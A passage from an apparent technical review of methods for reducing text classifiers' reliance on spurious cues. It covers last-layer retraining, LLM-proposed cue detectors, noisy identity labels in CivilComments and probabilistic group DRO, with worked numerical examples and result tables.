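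DFR starts with a network trained by ERM and discards its last layer. It then takes held-out data with group labels, keeps all of the smallest group and draws a random sample of the same size from each of the others. If φ(*x*) is the list of features for text *x*, DFR fits a logistic regression with weights *w* by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w \cdot \varphi(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

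The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes features that help little. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random samples and average the weights. The table gives their results for BERT.

| Training | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Last layer refitted on training data | 71.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 92.0% |
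| Last layer refitted on validation data | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer on examples the network had already trained on helped little. One likely reason is that the network had partly memorized these comments, so its features separated them more cleanly than new ones. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues fits this explanation. When they left the minority groups out of the network's training data, its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 8.4%. Refitting the last layer on balanced training data that included those groups raised it to 66.5%, well above the 58.0% for the network that had already trained on them.

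In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the refit to find out what Group DRO changes in a network. They trained networks by ERM, Group DRO and two kinds of reweighting on six datasets, then refitted the last layer of each. After the refit, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points, and DFR did not improve the best Group DRO networks. Group DRO therefore seems to help mostly by finding better last-layer weights, and much less by producing better features. For ERM networks, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 61.0% to 78.8% on CivilComments. The 78.8% is not comparable with the 70.1% in the table, because Izmailov and colleagues used four merged groups, as LaBonte and colleagues did.

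Refitting the last layer can't supply a feature the network never computed. In one artificial task, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit always matched the label in training. The network relied on the digit, and refitting recovered little information about the vehicle.

### How many group labels the refit needs

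DFR can work with a small balanced set because the last layer has few parameters. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the layer on about 500 images, using 2,048 features per image. With so few images, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. Retraining every layer from scratch on balanced validation data gave only 35.6%.

However, collecting the balanced set may take far more labels than the refit uses. The MultiNLI validation data contain 82,462 pairs, but only 613 are entailments with a listed negation word, so balancing the six groups leaves 3,678 pairs. Someone labelling random pairs by hand would have to go through about 13,500 to find 100 entailments with negation. A program can find these pairs automatically, but people usually have to read the comments to find identity mentions.

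Other methods can also use the same validation labels. JTT uses them only to choose settings, and its worst-group accuracy was 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. Spread Spurious Attribute, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses them to infer group labels for the training data and reached 76.6% and 69.9%. DFR is competitive with both at 74.7% and 70.1%, though the three methods are within a point of one another on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe later work by Qiu and colleagues that needs less group information. It refits the last layer on withheld training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss. The refit therefore depends on the network's errors, as JTT does, and has the same difficulties.

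### One cue from proposal to group label

Ravuru and Srivastava get group labels from code instead. For MultiNLI, they gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern came with a description and a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidate patterns. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. Merging near-duplicates left 172.

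One of them was negation in the hypothesis. Its code returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "never", "no", "not" and "don't". The code is only approximate because it splits the sentence at spaces and is case-sensitive, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" directly before a full stop.

The next stage measured how strongly each candidate predicts a label. The negation code returned true for 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the pairs for which it returned true were contradictions. Since the three labels were equally common, these figures imply that it returned true for about 14% of the other pairs. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the cue in the two sets, is then

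$$\frac{0.316 / 0.684}{0.14 / 0.86} \approx 2.8$$

The reported value is 2.86. To pass, a candidate needed a statistically significant association after correction for the number of tests and an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It had to meet both requirements again on a held-out 30% of the sample. Ravuru and Srivastava then ranked the candidates that passed by odds ratio, frequency and how reliably they predicted the label. They merged cues that tended to occur together and kept ten, including negation.

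The first stage checked whether a trained classifier used a cue by testing it on pairs that contained the cue but didn't have the label associated with it. For example, a classifier that relies on negation should label these pairs as contradictions more often than it does pairs without negation. All ten cues passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa. But the rates could also differ for another reason, such as one group of pairs being harder, so the next stage edited the pairs to remove the cue.

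In one edited pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that they do not, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote it to say that temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown", which still contradicts the premise. To confirm that edited pairs kept their intended labels, Qwen3-32B labelled each one without seeing the intended label, and code confirmed that the listed words were gone. The negation remains, because "cannot" is not on the list. The test therefore measures reliance on particular words and does not require the classifier to ignore what negation means.

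If *x*ᵢ′ is the edited version of pair *x*ᵢ, the measure is the average change in the probability that the classifier assigns to the cue's label:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ p(\text{contradiction} \mid x_i') - p(\text{contradiction} \mid x_i) \right]$$

A cue counted as confirmed if the probability fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was significant at the 1% level. For negation, the probability fell by an average of 7.9 points over 421 distinct pairs, and the cue was confirmed for both models.

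Part of that fall may come from changes in meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from the inference task and judged that 45 clearly kept the original label. Some of the other five had softened the claim, for example from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair and lowered the probability of contradiction by 60 points, the average would fall by six points even if the classifier did not rely on the listed words. The real distortion is probably smaller because the doubtful edits were borderline, but the reviewer saw only five pairs per cue, too few to correct the estimate for any single cue.

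Once a cue was confirmed, Ravuru and Srivastava used its code to assign group labels. For negation, they ran the code on the training set and divided the pairs into six groups by the code's result and the pair's label. They did the same for every confirmed cue, sampled equally from each cue's groups and pooled the samples. They then refitted the last layer on the pool, penalizing the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values. Finding the cues and generating the edits for MultiNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees.

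### Which cues the tests confirmed

The tests confirmed nine of the ten MultiNLI cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table gives five of the ten.

| Cue | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
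| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

The falls appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below three points for the cues that only BERT used.

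The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. But the cue may have failed because there were too few pairs. The average fall was nearly as large as for negation, and they calculate that a test with only 27 pairs would detect such an effect about a third of the time.

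Finding overlap and negation again is a useful check, because earlier work had established both cues. It is weaker evidence that the method would find cues in unfamiliar data, because GPT-4o's training data may have included published accounts of MultiNLI's flaws.

Ravuru and Srivastava also checked sentiment classification, using two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical stage selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues occurred often enough to test, and none was confirmed for BERT. Removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to recognize. The edit had to remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, so an unchanged prediction means that BERT recognized the sentiment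 from the remaining text. It does not show that BERT ignores "terrible" when the word is present.

For CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 candidates, and ten passed the statistical stage. Six of the ten contain identity words from the benchmark's categories, and together cover six of its eight identities (Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White and LGBTQ), but not male or female. The other four are words about social issues such as racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot".

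The test confirmed all ten cues for both models. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43.0 points, and removing derogatory words lowered it by 66.8. These figures overstate the effect of each cue. When a comment contained several cues, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, so the drop attributed to a religious word may include the effect of deleting a nearby insult. A stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others confirmed nine of the ten for BERT, all except interjections.

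The feature with the largest effect, the presence of an insult, is hardly spurious, because insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. The edits show whether a classifier uses a feature, but someone still has to judge whether using it is wrong for the task.

### Worst-group accuracy with the generated groups

Ravuru and Srivastava compared DFR with product-of-experts training and several other methods that also used the groups. One of these was SCER, by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. SCER adds two terms to the loss on the worst group while the whole network trains. It first averages the features of the examples in each group. The difference between averages for the same label with and without the cue gives a spurious direction, Δ_s. The difference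 between labels when the cue is held constant gives a core direction, Δ_c. If β_j contains the last layer's weights for label *j* and there are *m* labels, SCER minimizes

$$L_{\text{worst}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\beta_j \cdot \Delta_s}{\|\beta_j\|} - \frac{\lambda_c}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\beta_j \cdot \Delta_c}{\|\beta_j\|}$$

Here ‖β_j‖ is the spread of label *j*'s score across texts. The middle term is large when the cue's presence changes the scores of examples with the same label, and the last term rewards scores that separate the labels. Park and colleagues' method requires a group label for every training example, and the generated code provides these labels.

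The table gives worst-group accuracy on both text benchmarks, averaged over three runs. The MultiNLI groups are the usual six, defined by negation and label. For CivilComments, the BERT results use the nine cues that passed the stricter test, and the RoBERTa results use all ten.

| Method | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.07% | 71.26% | 58.97% | 55.66% |
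| DFR | 37.93% | 70.88% | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| Whole network fine-tuned on the groups | 68.58% | 73.95% | 67.03% | 71.78% |
| Product of experts | 71.26% | 77.01% | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| SCER | 73.93% | 77.01% | 67.06% | 67.57% |

On CivilComments, DFR improved BERT's worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the generated groups match hand-labelled ones, based on the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for hand-labelled groups in 2022. But Ravuru and Srivastava did not rerun DFR with the hand-made labels. Their ERM network also started about three points higher than Kirichenko's, and they refitted the last layer on training data instead of validation data. A fair comparison would refit the same network once with each kind of label.

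It is also unclear whether the whole procedure avoided identity labels. The code that forms the groups doesn't need them, but Ravuru and Srivastava don't report which data they used to choose the settings for CivilComments. Choosing them by worst-group validation accuracy would require identity labels. For each model, they also show the set of cues that scored higher on the test data. This matters little, because BERT reached 70.67% with all ten cues, a difference of 1.17 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

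To see what the generated cues contributed, they repeated the refit for BERT with cues from simpler sources.

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Ten most predictive single words | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| Predictive words that passed the statistical stage | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language-model proposals without the statistical stage | 65.10% | 89.71% |
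| Full procedure | 71.84% | 90.99% |

The ten most predictive words were all insults and matched none of the eight identities, yet using them raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points. With the statistical stage, single words closed 9.2 of the 12.9 points between ERM and the full procedure. Class balancing probably accounts for much of this gain, because drawing equally from a cue's groups produces as many toxic comments as non-toxic ones, whatever the cue. Koh and colleagues had already reached 69.2% by balancing the classes alone. Ravuru and Srivastava did not include a refit that balanced only the classes, so the contribution of the identity groups remains unclear. The best available estimate is the identity groups' lead of 3.65 points over the filtered single words.

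### Why DFR did well on toxicity and badly on inference

On MultiNLI, DFR with the generated groups lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points and its average accuracy by 3.4. It also did not improve accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. A version of product-of-experts training that also reweights the groups raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the contrast to the different kinds of cue in the two datasets. In CivilComments, the cues all point towards toxicity, and the network's features already separate toxic from non-toxic comments well, so retraining the last layer is enough. The MultiNLI cues involve relations between two sentences and point to three different labels, so a last layer that only reweights fixed features may be unable to correct them all at once.

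This explanation is plausible for overlap. To solve HANS, a network has to work out who did what to whom, and a BERT model trained on MultiNLI may not compute features that let the last layer do this easily. The explanation is less convincing for negation, because Kirichenko and colleagues improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on the negation groups by 5.6 points when they refitted the last layer on training data, and by 8.8 points when they refitted it on validation data. BERT's features must therefore contain enough information to handle negation better than ERM does.

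The poor result may instead come from how the refit combined the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced nine cues at once, including three that measure overlap, and the resulting pool may not be balanced for negation. BERT's last layer was also hard to estimate reliably. With the L1 penalty used in the original DFR, BERT's average MultiNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The worst-group score is also uncertain because that group has only 87 pairs, all neutral with negation, so each pair changes the score by more than a point.

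DFR made BERT less sensitive to the cues. On edited MultiNLI pairs, it reduced the average change in probability by 62%, compared with 52% for product-of-experts training. But worst-group accuracy fell sharply under DFR, while it improved under product-of-experts training. A smaller change in probability does not imply better predictions, because a classifier can become less sensitive to a cue just by becoming less certain about everything.

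SCER's lead on MultiNLI also needs qualifying, because Ravuru and Srivastava trained SCER with the standard negation groups, the same groups that define the score, while DFR and product-of-experts training used the generated cues.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed abuse

Product-of-experts training had lower worst-group accuracy on CivilComments with the generated cues (65.96%) than with the ten most predictive words (69.34%). Compared with the average for the three simpler sources of cues, the generated cues raised the classifier's accuracy on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, by 0.12 to 6.10 points, and lowered it on toxic comments about each identity, by 0.90 to 5.86 points.

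The training objective can produce this pattern. The bias-only model takes only the cues as input and predicts toxicity when a comment contains an identity term and an insult. As with negation words, the main model therefore learns little from toxic comments that fit this prediction and much more from harmless comments that contradict it. The bias-only model is removed after training, and the main model on its own tends to give comments with these terms lower toxicity scores.

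Ravuru and Srivastava likewise attribute the result to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. Accuracy averaged over all 16 groups was 77.64% with the generated cues and 78.07% with the single words, so the two versions differ mainly in which errors they make. A moderation system trained with the generated cues would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about the groups but miss more abuse aimed at them. This tradeoff lowers worst-group accuracy because the hardest comments in the benchmark are toxic.

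### Cues that code cannot express

The method can only find cues that a short program can detect, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge usually excludes topic and style. In toxicity data, for example, no short word list captures African American English. A language model could judge the dialect of each text directly, but its judgements would need checking. In a trial with simple patterns, Qwen3-32B's answers matched those of code on 93.9% of cases overall and on 84.8% when the pattern combined several conditions, so Ravuru and Srivastava used code to assign the groups.

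Even when the cue is an identity, the program only matches listed words, so it can miss a comment that discusses Muslims without using any of them, or flag one that uses "black" to describe a car. The male and female categories are missing, which suggests another gap. The statistical stage kept only the ten highest-ranked cues, so an identity with a weaker link to toxicity could drop out even if the classifier treats it unfairly.

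## Group labels assigned by annotators or estimated with error

Human annotators assigned the identity labels in CivilComments, so the labels can capture mentions that a word list would miss. Borkan and colleagues give the examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". But the labels also depend on how each annotator read the comment, whereas a word-matching program applies the same rule to every comment.

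### What an identity label records

CivilComments scores each comment for each identity by the share of raters who thought the comment referred to that identity. A score of 0.3 for "Muslim" means that three in ten raters saw a reference to Muslims. The score does not measure how much of the comment is about Muslims, and it gives no information about who wrote the comment.

Researchers have described the labels in ways that obscure this point. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses 448,000 of the comments to study how classification errors distort statistical results. It calls the label "disclosure" of personal identity, which suggests that the commenters revealed something about themselves.

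Papers also differ on how many raters labeled each comment. Koh and colleagues report at least ten, while *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* reports up to ten, with more for selected comments. The number matters most for low scores, because one rater's vote produces a score of 0.1 in a panel of ten and 0.25 in a panel of four. Borkan and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed about identities. They acknowledge that their bias measures assume reliable labels, and they collected many ratings per comment to make that assumption safer.

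### How the cut-off changes the group

Most methods need a yes-or-no label for each comment, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Adragna and colleagues counted a comment as being about an identity if its score for that identity was above zero, whereas CivilComments-WILDS uses a majority vote. They chose the lower cut-off because few comments had high scores for any identity. They counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and they dropped comments about more than one of their four identities.

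An invented example shows how the cut-off changes the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments mention an identity and ten raters judge each comment independently. Each rater recognizes a true mention 70% of the time and wrongly reports a mention in 2% of the other comments.

| Cut-off | True mentions included | Other comments included | Share of the group that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater | 100 | 165 | 38% |
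| At least six of ten raters | 85 | 0 | 100% |

The loose cut-off puts many comments about something else in the group, and the strict one leaves out 15 true mentions. In real data, raters may also disagree because a reference is vague, and then neither cut-off is clearly right.

The two cut-offs seem to select different comments. In the CivilComments-WILDS test data, 31.5% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, while Adragna and colleagues report about 28%. A looser cut-off could lower the rate by admitting comments with only a weak connection to Black people, but the two sets of comments also differ in other ways.

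The way identities are merged also affects which comments belong to a group. Koh and colleagues combined five of the original categories into "LGBTQ", and a comment belongs to the merged group if it belongs to any of the five. If 40% of raters chose "homosexual" and a different 40% chose "transgender", neither category would have a majority, so the comment would fall outside the merged group even though 80% of raters saw an LGBTQ identity in it.

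### Who the annotators are

Raters' identities and beliefs affect their toxicity ratings too. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) cites an earlier study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average, and notes that the difference could have several causes. The paper also released new ratings of CivilComments examples for toxicity, insults, threats, identity attacks and profanity to study the effect of rater identity.

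These differences affect the groups as well as the labels. If a different panel reversed the toxicity vote on a comment about Black people, the comment would move from one group to the other, and a prediction that had counted as correct would become an error. Adding raters makes the vote more stable but does not remove a leaning that most of them share. A single view also may not represent a whole community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture how communities' attitudes towards reclaimed language vary.

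### What group errors do to a measured gap

Suppose a classifier is 60% accurate on a group that makes up 10% of the data and 90% accurate on the rest. Someone then flips 20% of the group labels at random. The result for 1,000 comments is as follows.

| | Labelled as in the group | Labelled as outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in the group | 80 | 20 |
| Truly outside it | 180 | 720 |
| Classified correctly | 210 | 660 |
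| Measured accuracy | 80.8% | 89.2% |

A gap of 30 points now looks like one of 8.4. If the errors in the group labels are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the measured gap is

$$\text{true gap} \times \left[ P(\text{in group} \mid \text{labelled in}) - P(\text{in group} \mid \text{labelled out}) \right]$$

which here is 30 × (0.308 − 0.027). Most of the shrinkage comes from the 180 comments wrongly included. If annotators only missed 20% of the true members and never added anyone, the measured gap would be 29.3 points. If they only added 20% of the outsiders, it would be 10.7. For a rare identity, a cut-off that misses some mentions can therefore distort the gap less than one that admits many false ones.

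A researcher who knows these probabilities, for instance from checking a small sample by hand, can divide the measured gap by 0.281 to recover the true gap. This division also magnifies sampling error, so an error of one point in the measured gap becomes 3.6 points in the corrected gap.

The correction fails when annotators' errors are related to the classifier's errors, and the measured gap can then be either too small or too large. Suppose annotators miss 20 true members and wrongly include none. If the classifier gets all 20 of those comments wrong, perhaps because the reference is hard to recognize, accuracy on the labelled group is 75% and the gap is 13 points. If it gets all 20 right, accuracy is 50% and the gap is 40 points.

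### Guarantees for the true groups

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied what happens when a classifier satisfies a fairness criterion on noisy groups. One such criterion is that the share of positive examples it catches in each group should be no lower than its overall share. If *p*ⱼ is the distribution of examples in true group *j* and *p̂*ⱼ the distribution in the noisy group, the total variation distance between them is

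$$\text{TV}(p_j, \hat{p}_j) = \max_{A} \left| p_j(A) - \hat{p}_j(A) \right|$$

where *A* ranges over all possible sets of examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier that meets the criterion on the noisy group can violate it on the true group by at most this distance. The bound covers any criterion based on rates, such as false positive rates.

The distance is hard to measure directly, so they also prove that it is no larger than the share of true members with a wrong group label, provided that the errors leave the group's size unchanged. The example above does not meet this condition, because random flipping enlarged the group from 100 comments to 260. There, 20% of the true members have a wrong label, but the accuracies on the true and labelled groups differ by 20.8 points, more than the 20 points the bound would allow. If 20 members had instead changed places with 20 outsiders,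 the labelled group would have an accuracy of 66%, only 6 points above the true 60%.

Their first remedy is distributionally robust optimization around each noisy group. Training requires the classifier to satisfy the criterion on every distribution within a distance γⱼ of the noisy one:

$$\min_{\theta} f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde{p}_j:\, \text{TV}(\tilde{p}_j, \hat{p}_j) \le \gamma_j} \tilde{g}_j(\theta) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } j$$

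Here *f* is the ordinary training loss and *g̃*ⱼ is the violation on the distribution *p̃*ⱼ. If γⱼ is large enough to include the true group, the criterion holds on that group as well. This approach is conservative, since with γⱼ = 0.1, for example, a classifier would need 90% accuracy on the noisy group to guarantee 80% on the true one.

The other remedy, soft group assignments, uses a small clean sample that records each example's true and noisy groups. The sample gives the probability of each true group given each noisy label. Training then requires the criterion to hold for every assignment of examples to true groups that is consistent with those probabilities.

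In the earlier table's example, such a sample would show that about 80 of the 260 comments labelled as in the group belong there, along with 20 of the other 740, but not which ones. The classifier gets 50 of the 260 wrong and 80 of the 740. In the worst case, the group's 100 true members include all 50 errors from the 260 and 20 of the errors from the 740, so accuracy is 30%. In the best case they include no errors, and accuracy is 100%. The true value of 60% lies within this range, but narrowing the range to a single number requires assuming that the two kinds of error are unrelated. A bound based on distance alone is looser, with a lowest possible accuracy of 11.5%, because up to 69% of the labelled group may differ from the true one.

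Wang and colleagues tested both remedies on tables of personal data rather than text. They predicted high income from census records of 48,842 people in three racial groups, and credit default for 30,000 people in three educational groups. They reassigned between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Models trained as if the noisy labels were correct violated the criteria on the true groups more as the noise increased. Both remedies satisfied the criteria on average at every noise level but made more prediction errors, and the distance-based method generally made more than soft assignments did. Random reassignment changes the sizes of unequal groups, so the shortcut for setting γⱼ may not have held exactly in these experiments.

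### Group DRO with probabilities

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the uncertainty about each example's group and use it during training. Their method, PG-DRO, gives example *i* a weight *Q*ᵢ_g between zero and one for each group *g*, and minimizes

$$\max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i Q_{ig} \, \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$$

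If a toxic comment has a loss of 2.0 and a 70% probability of mentioning an identity, it adds 1.4 to the total for toxic comments with a mention and 0.6 to the total for those without. The final term gives small groups extra weight, and *C* controls how much. When every probability is zero or one, the method reduces to Group DRO with the same adjustment for group size.

The raters' shares in CivilComments could serve as such weights, but Ghosal and Li estimated the probabilities with a classifier trained on group-labelled validation data. They trained BERT on both text benchmarks. Spread Spurious Attribute, in the table below, instead assigns each example to a single inferred group.

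| Method | Data with group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 92.6% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation | 76.6% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
| PG-DRO | Validation | 78.9% | 81.0% | 73.6% | 89.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 77.5% | 81.4% | 69.1% | 87.7% |

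Estimated probabilities thus did at least as well as having a recorded label for every training example. Ambiguous group membership is a plausible explanation for CivilComments, where raters disagree about mentions, but a less convincing one for MultiNLI, where a search for four words assigns the negation groups unambiguously. The MultiNLI probabilities may have captured other negations, such as "not". The difference may also be chance, since it is only 1.4 points and the standard deviations over repeated runs are about one point.

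The text results also do not isolate the effect of using probabilities, because Ghosal and Li took the scores for Spread Spurious Attribute from an earlier paper. On images, they ran a controlled comparison between training with the estimated probabilities and training with each example assigned to its most likely group. Using probabilities raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points on Waterbirds and by 0 to 1.9 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a cue for hair colour.

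### Whether to ignore noisy annotations

Group-label errors can also undo the rebalancing that last-layer methods such as DFR rely on. Stromberg and colleagues (2024), cited in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), argue for ignoring noisy group annotations.

Even a low error rate in recording the cue can matter. In the earlier example, the network's core feature agrees with the label in 85% of examples and its cue agrees in 95%. With correct records, balancing the groups removed the cue's weight and left the core feature's at 1.73. If some records of the cue are wrong at random, the rare groups, in which the cue and the label disagree, fill up with misrecorded examples from the common groups.

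| Cue records that are wrong | Share of the rare groups that truly belongs there | Cue agrees with the label after balancing | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 32% | 84% | 1.63 |
| 20% | 17% | 91% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 2.94 |

At an error rate of 5%, half of the examples in the rare groups are misassigned. Above about 11%, the cue again outweighs the core feature, and the classifier is wrong whenever the cue misleads. At 50%, the records contain no information, so balancing has no effect on the cue.

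The case for ignoring the annotations is thus strongest when the cue is nearly perfect and the annotations contain many errors. At a 5% error rate, using the noisy annotations still reduces the cue's weight by more than half. Errors do less harm when the cue is weaker, because the rare groups are larger. If the cue agreed with the label in only 62% of examples, as the mention of any identity does in CivilComments, then at an error rate of 10%, 85% of the examples annotated as belonging to the rare groups would belong there, and balancing would reduce the agreement to 54%. A researcher who discards the annotations has to replace them, either by balancing the classes alone or by inferring groups from a model's errors, and inferred groups can be far less accurate than the noisy annotations.

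### Choosing which groups to balance

Accurate group labels do not help if they describe the wrong attribute. Alloula and colleagues open with a model that made more accurate diagnoses from chest X-rays for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared at different rates in men's and women's images.

They recreated this structure in four datasets. Three consist of images. The fourth is CivilComments, where the cue is any mention of gender and the second attribute is any mention of religion. In the training data, the cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples for one value of the second attribute and 80% for the other. On such data, a classifier that used only the gender mention would show a 15-point gap in accuracy between comments with and without a mention of religion, even though it ignored religion.

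The proportions they chose make it possible to calculate what balancing achieves. Each label is equally common, as is each value of both attributes.

| Groups sampled equally | Cue agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| None (original data) | 87.5% |
| Religion and label | 87.5% |
| Gender and label | 50% |
| Gender, religion and label | 50% |
| Gender and label, with 20% of gender records wrong | 80% |

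Balancing by religion and label changes nothing because those four groups are already the same size. Group DRO could shift weight between them, but even the most favourable group has an agreement of 80%. Closing the gap between religious categories requires balancing by gender.

Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with Group DRO, balanced sampling and two methods that change the network's design or representation. Their groupings ranged from single attributes to random groups, and some had up to half of the labels wrong. Across the datasets, some groupings led to much better results than ERM and others to much worse. They explain the differences by how closely a weighted mixture of the chosen groups can match the unbiased test data. They conclude that a disparity between groups is not enough reason to use those groups for mitigation, and that making a model fair across one set of groups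 may require balancing a different set. Most of this evidence comes from images, and the biases in all four datasets are partly artificial.

An earlier result from CivilComments-WILDS in its natural proportions fits the same conclusion. Koh and colleagues found that a classifier trained with balanced classes was least accurate on non-toxic comments when they mentioned Black people, so they divided the training data by whether a comment mentioned Black people as well as by class.

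| Groups | Balanced sampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and non-toxic | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Toxicity and mention of Black people | 66.2% | 70.0% |

Under balanced sampling, comments that mention Black people rise from less than 4% of the training data to half of the sample. Accuracy on these comments improved slightly but fell for some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO gained less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. It performed about the same with 512 groups, one for every combination of the eight identities and the toxicity label.

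## Fine-tuned language models and reward models

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers the size of BERT. More pretraining makes classifiers more accurate overall, but its effect on spurious cues depends on the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text. On HANS pairs where overlap between the sentences wrongly suggests entailment, RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the broadest version of the shortcut, compared with 9.5% for BERT. On the two narrower versions, it scored 30.2% and 40.7%, well above BERT's 1.4% and 5.3% but still worse than guessing. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points lower than BERT's. Better pretraining can teach a network more about sentence structure, but it doesn't remove the link between identities and toxicity from the fine-tuning data.

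### Truncating the weight change

In the workshop paper *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) looked for the spurious cue in what fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned language models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. The cue was the mention of an identity in CivilComments, and word overlap in MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP (question pairs labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing).

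Their method works on each weight matrix after training has finished. It subtracts the matrix before fine-tuning from the matrix after it, and splits the difference Δ*W* into simple pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction of input, *v*ᵢ, and produces output along one direction, *u*ᵢ. The singular value σᵢ gives the strength of the response. Sun and Troitskii keep the *k* pieces with the largest singular values, add them back to the original matrix and discard the rest. A two-by-two change shows the effect:

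$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

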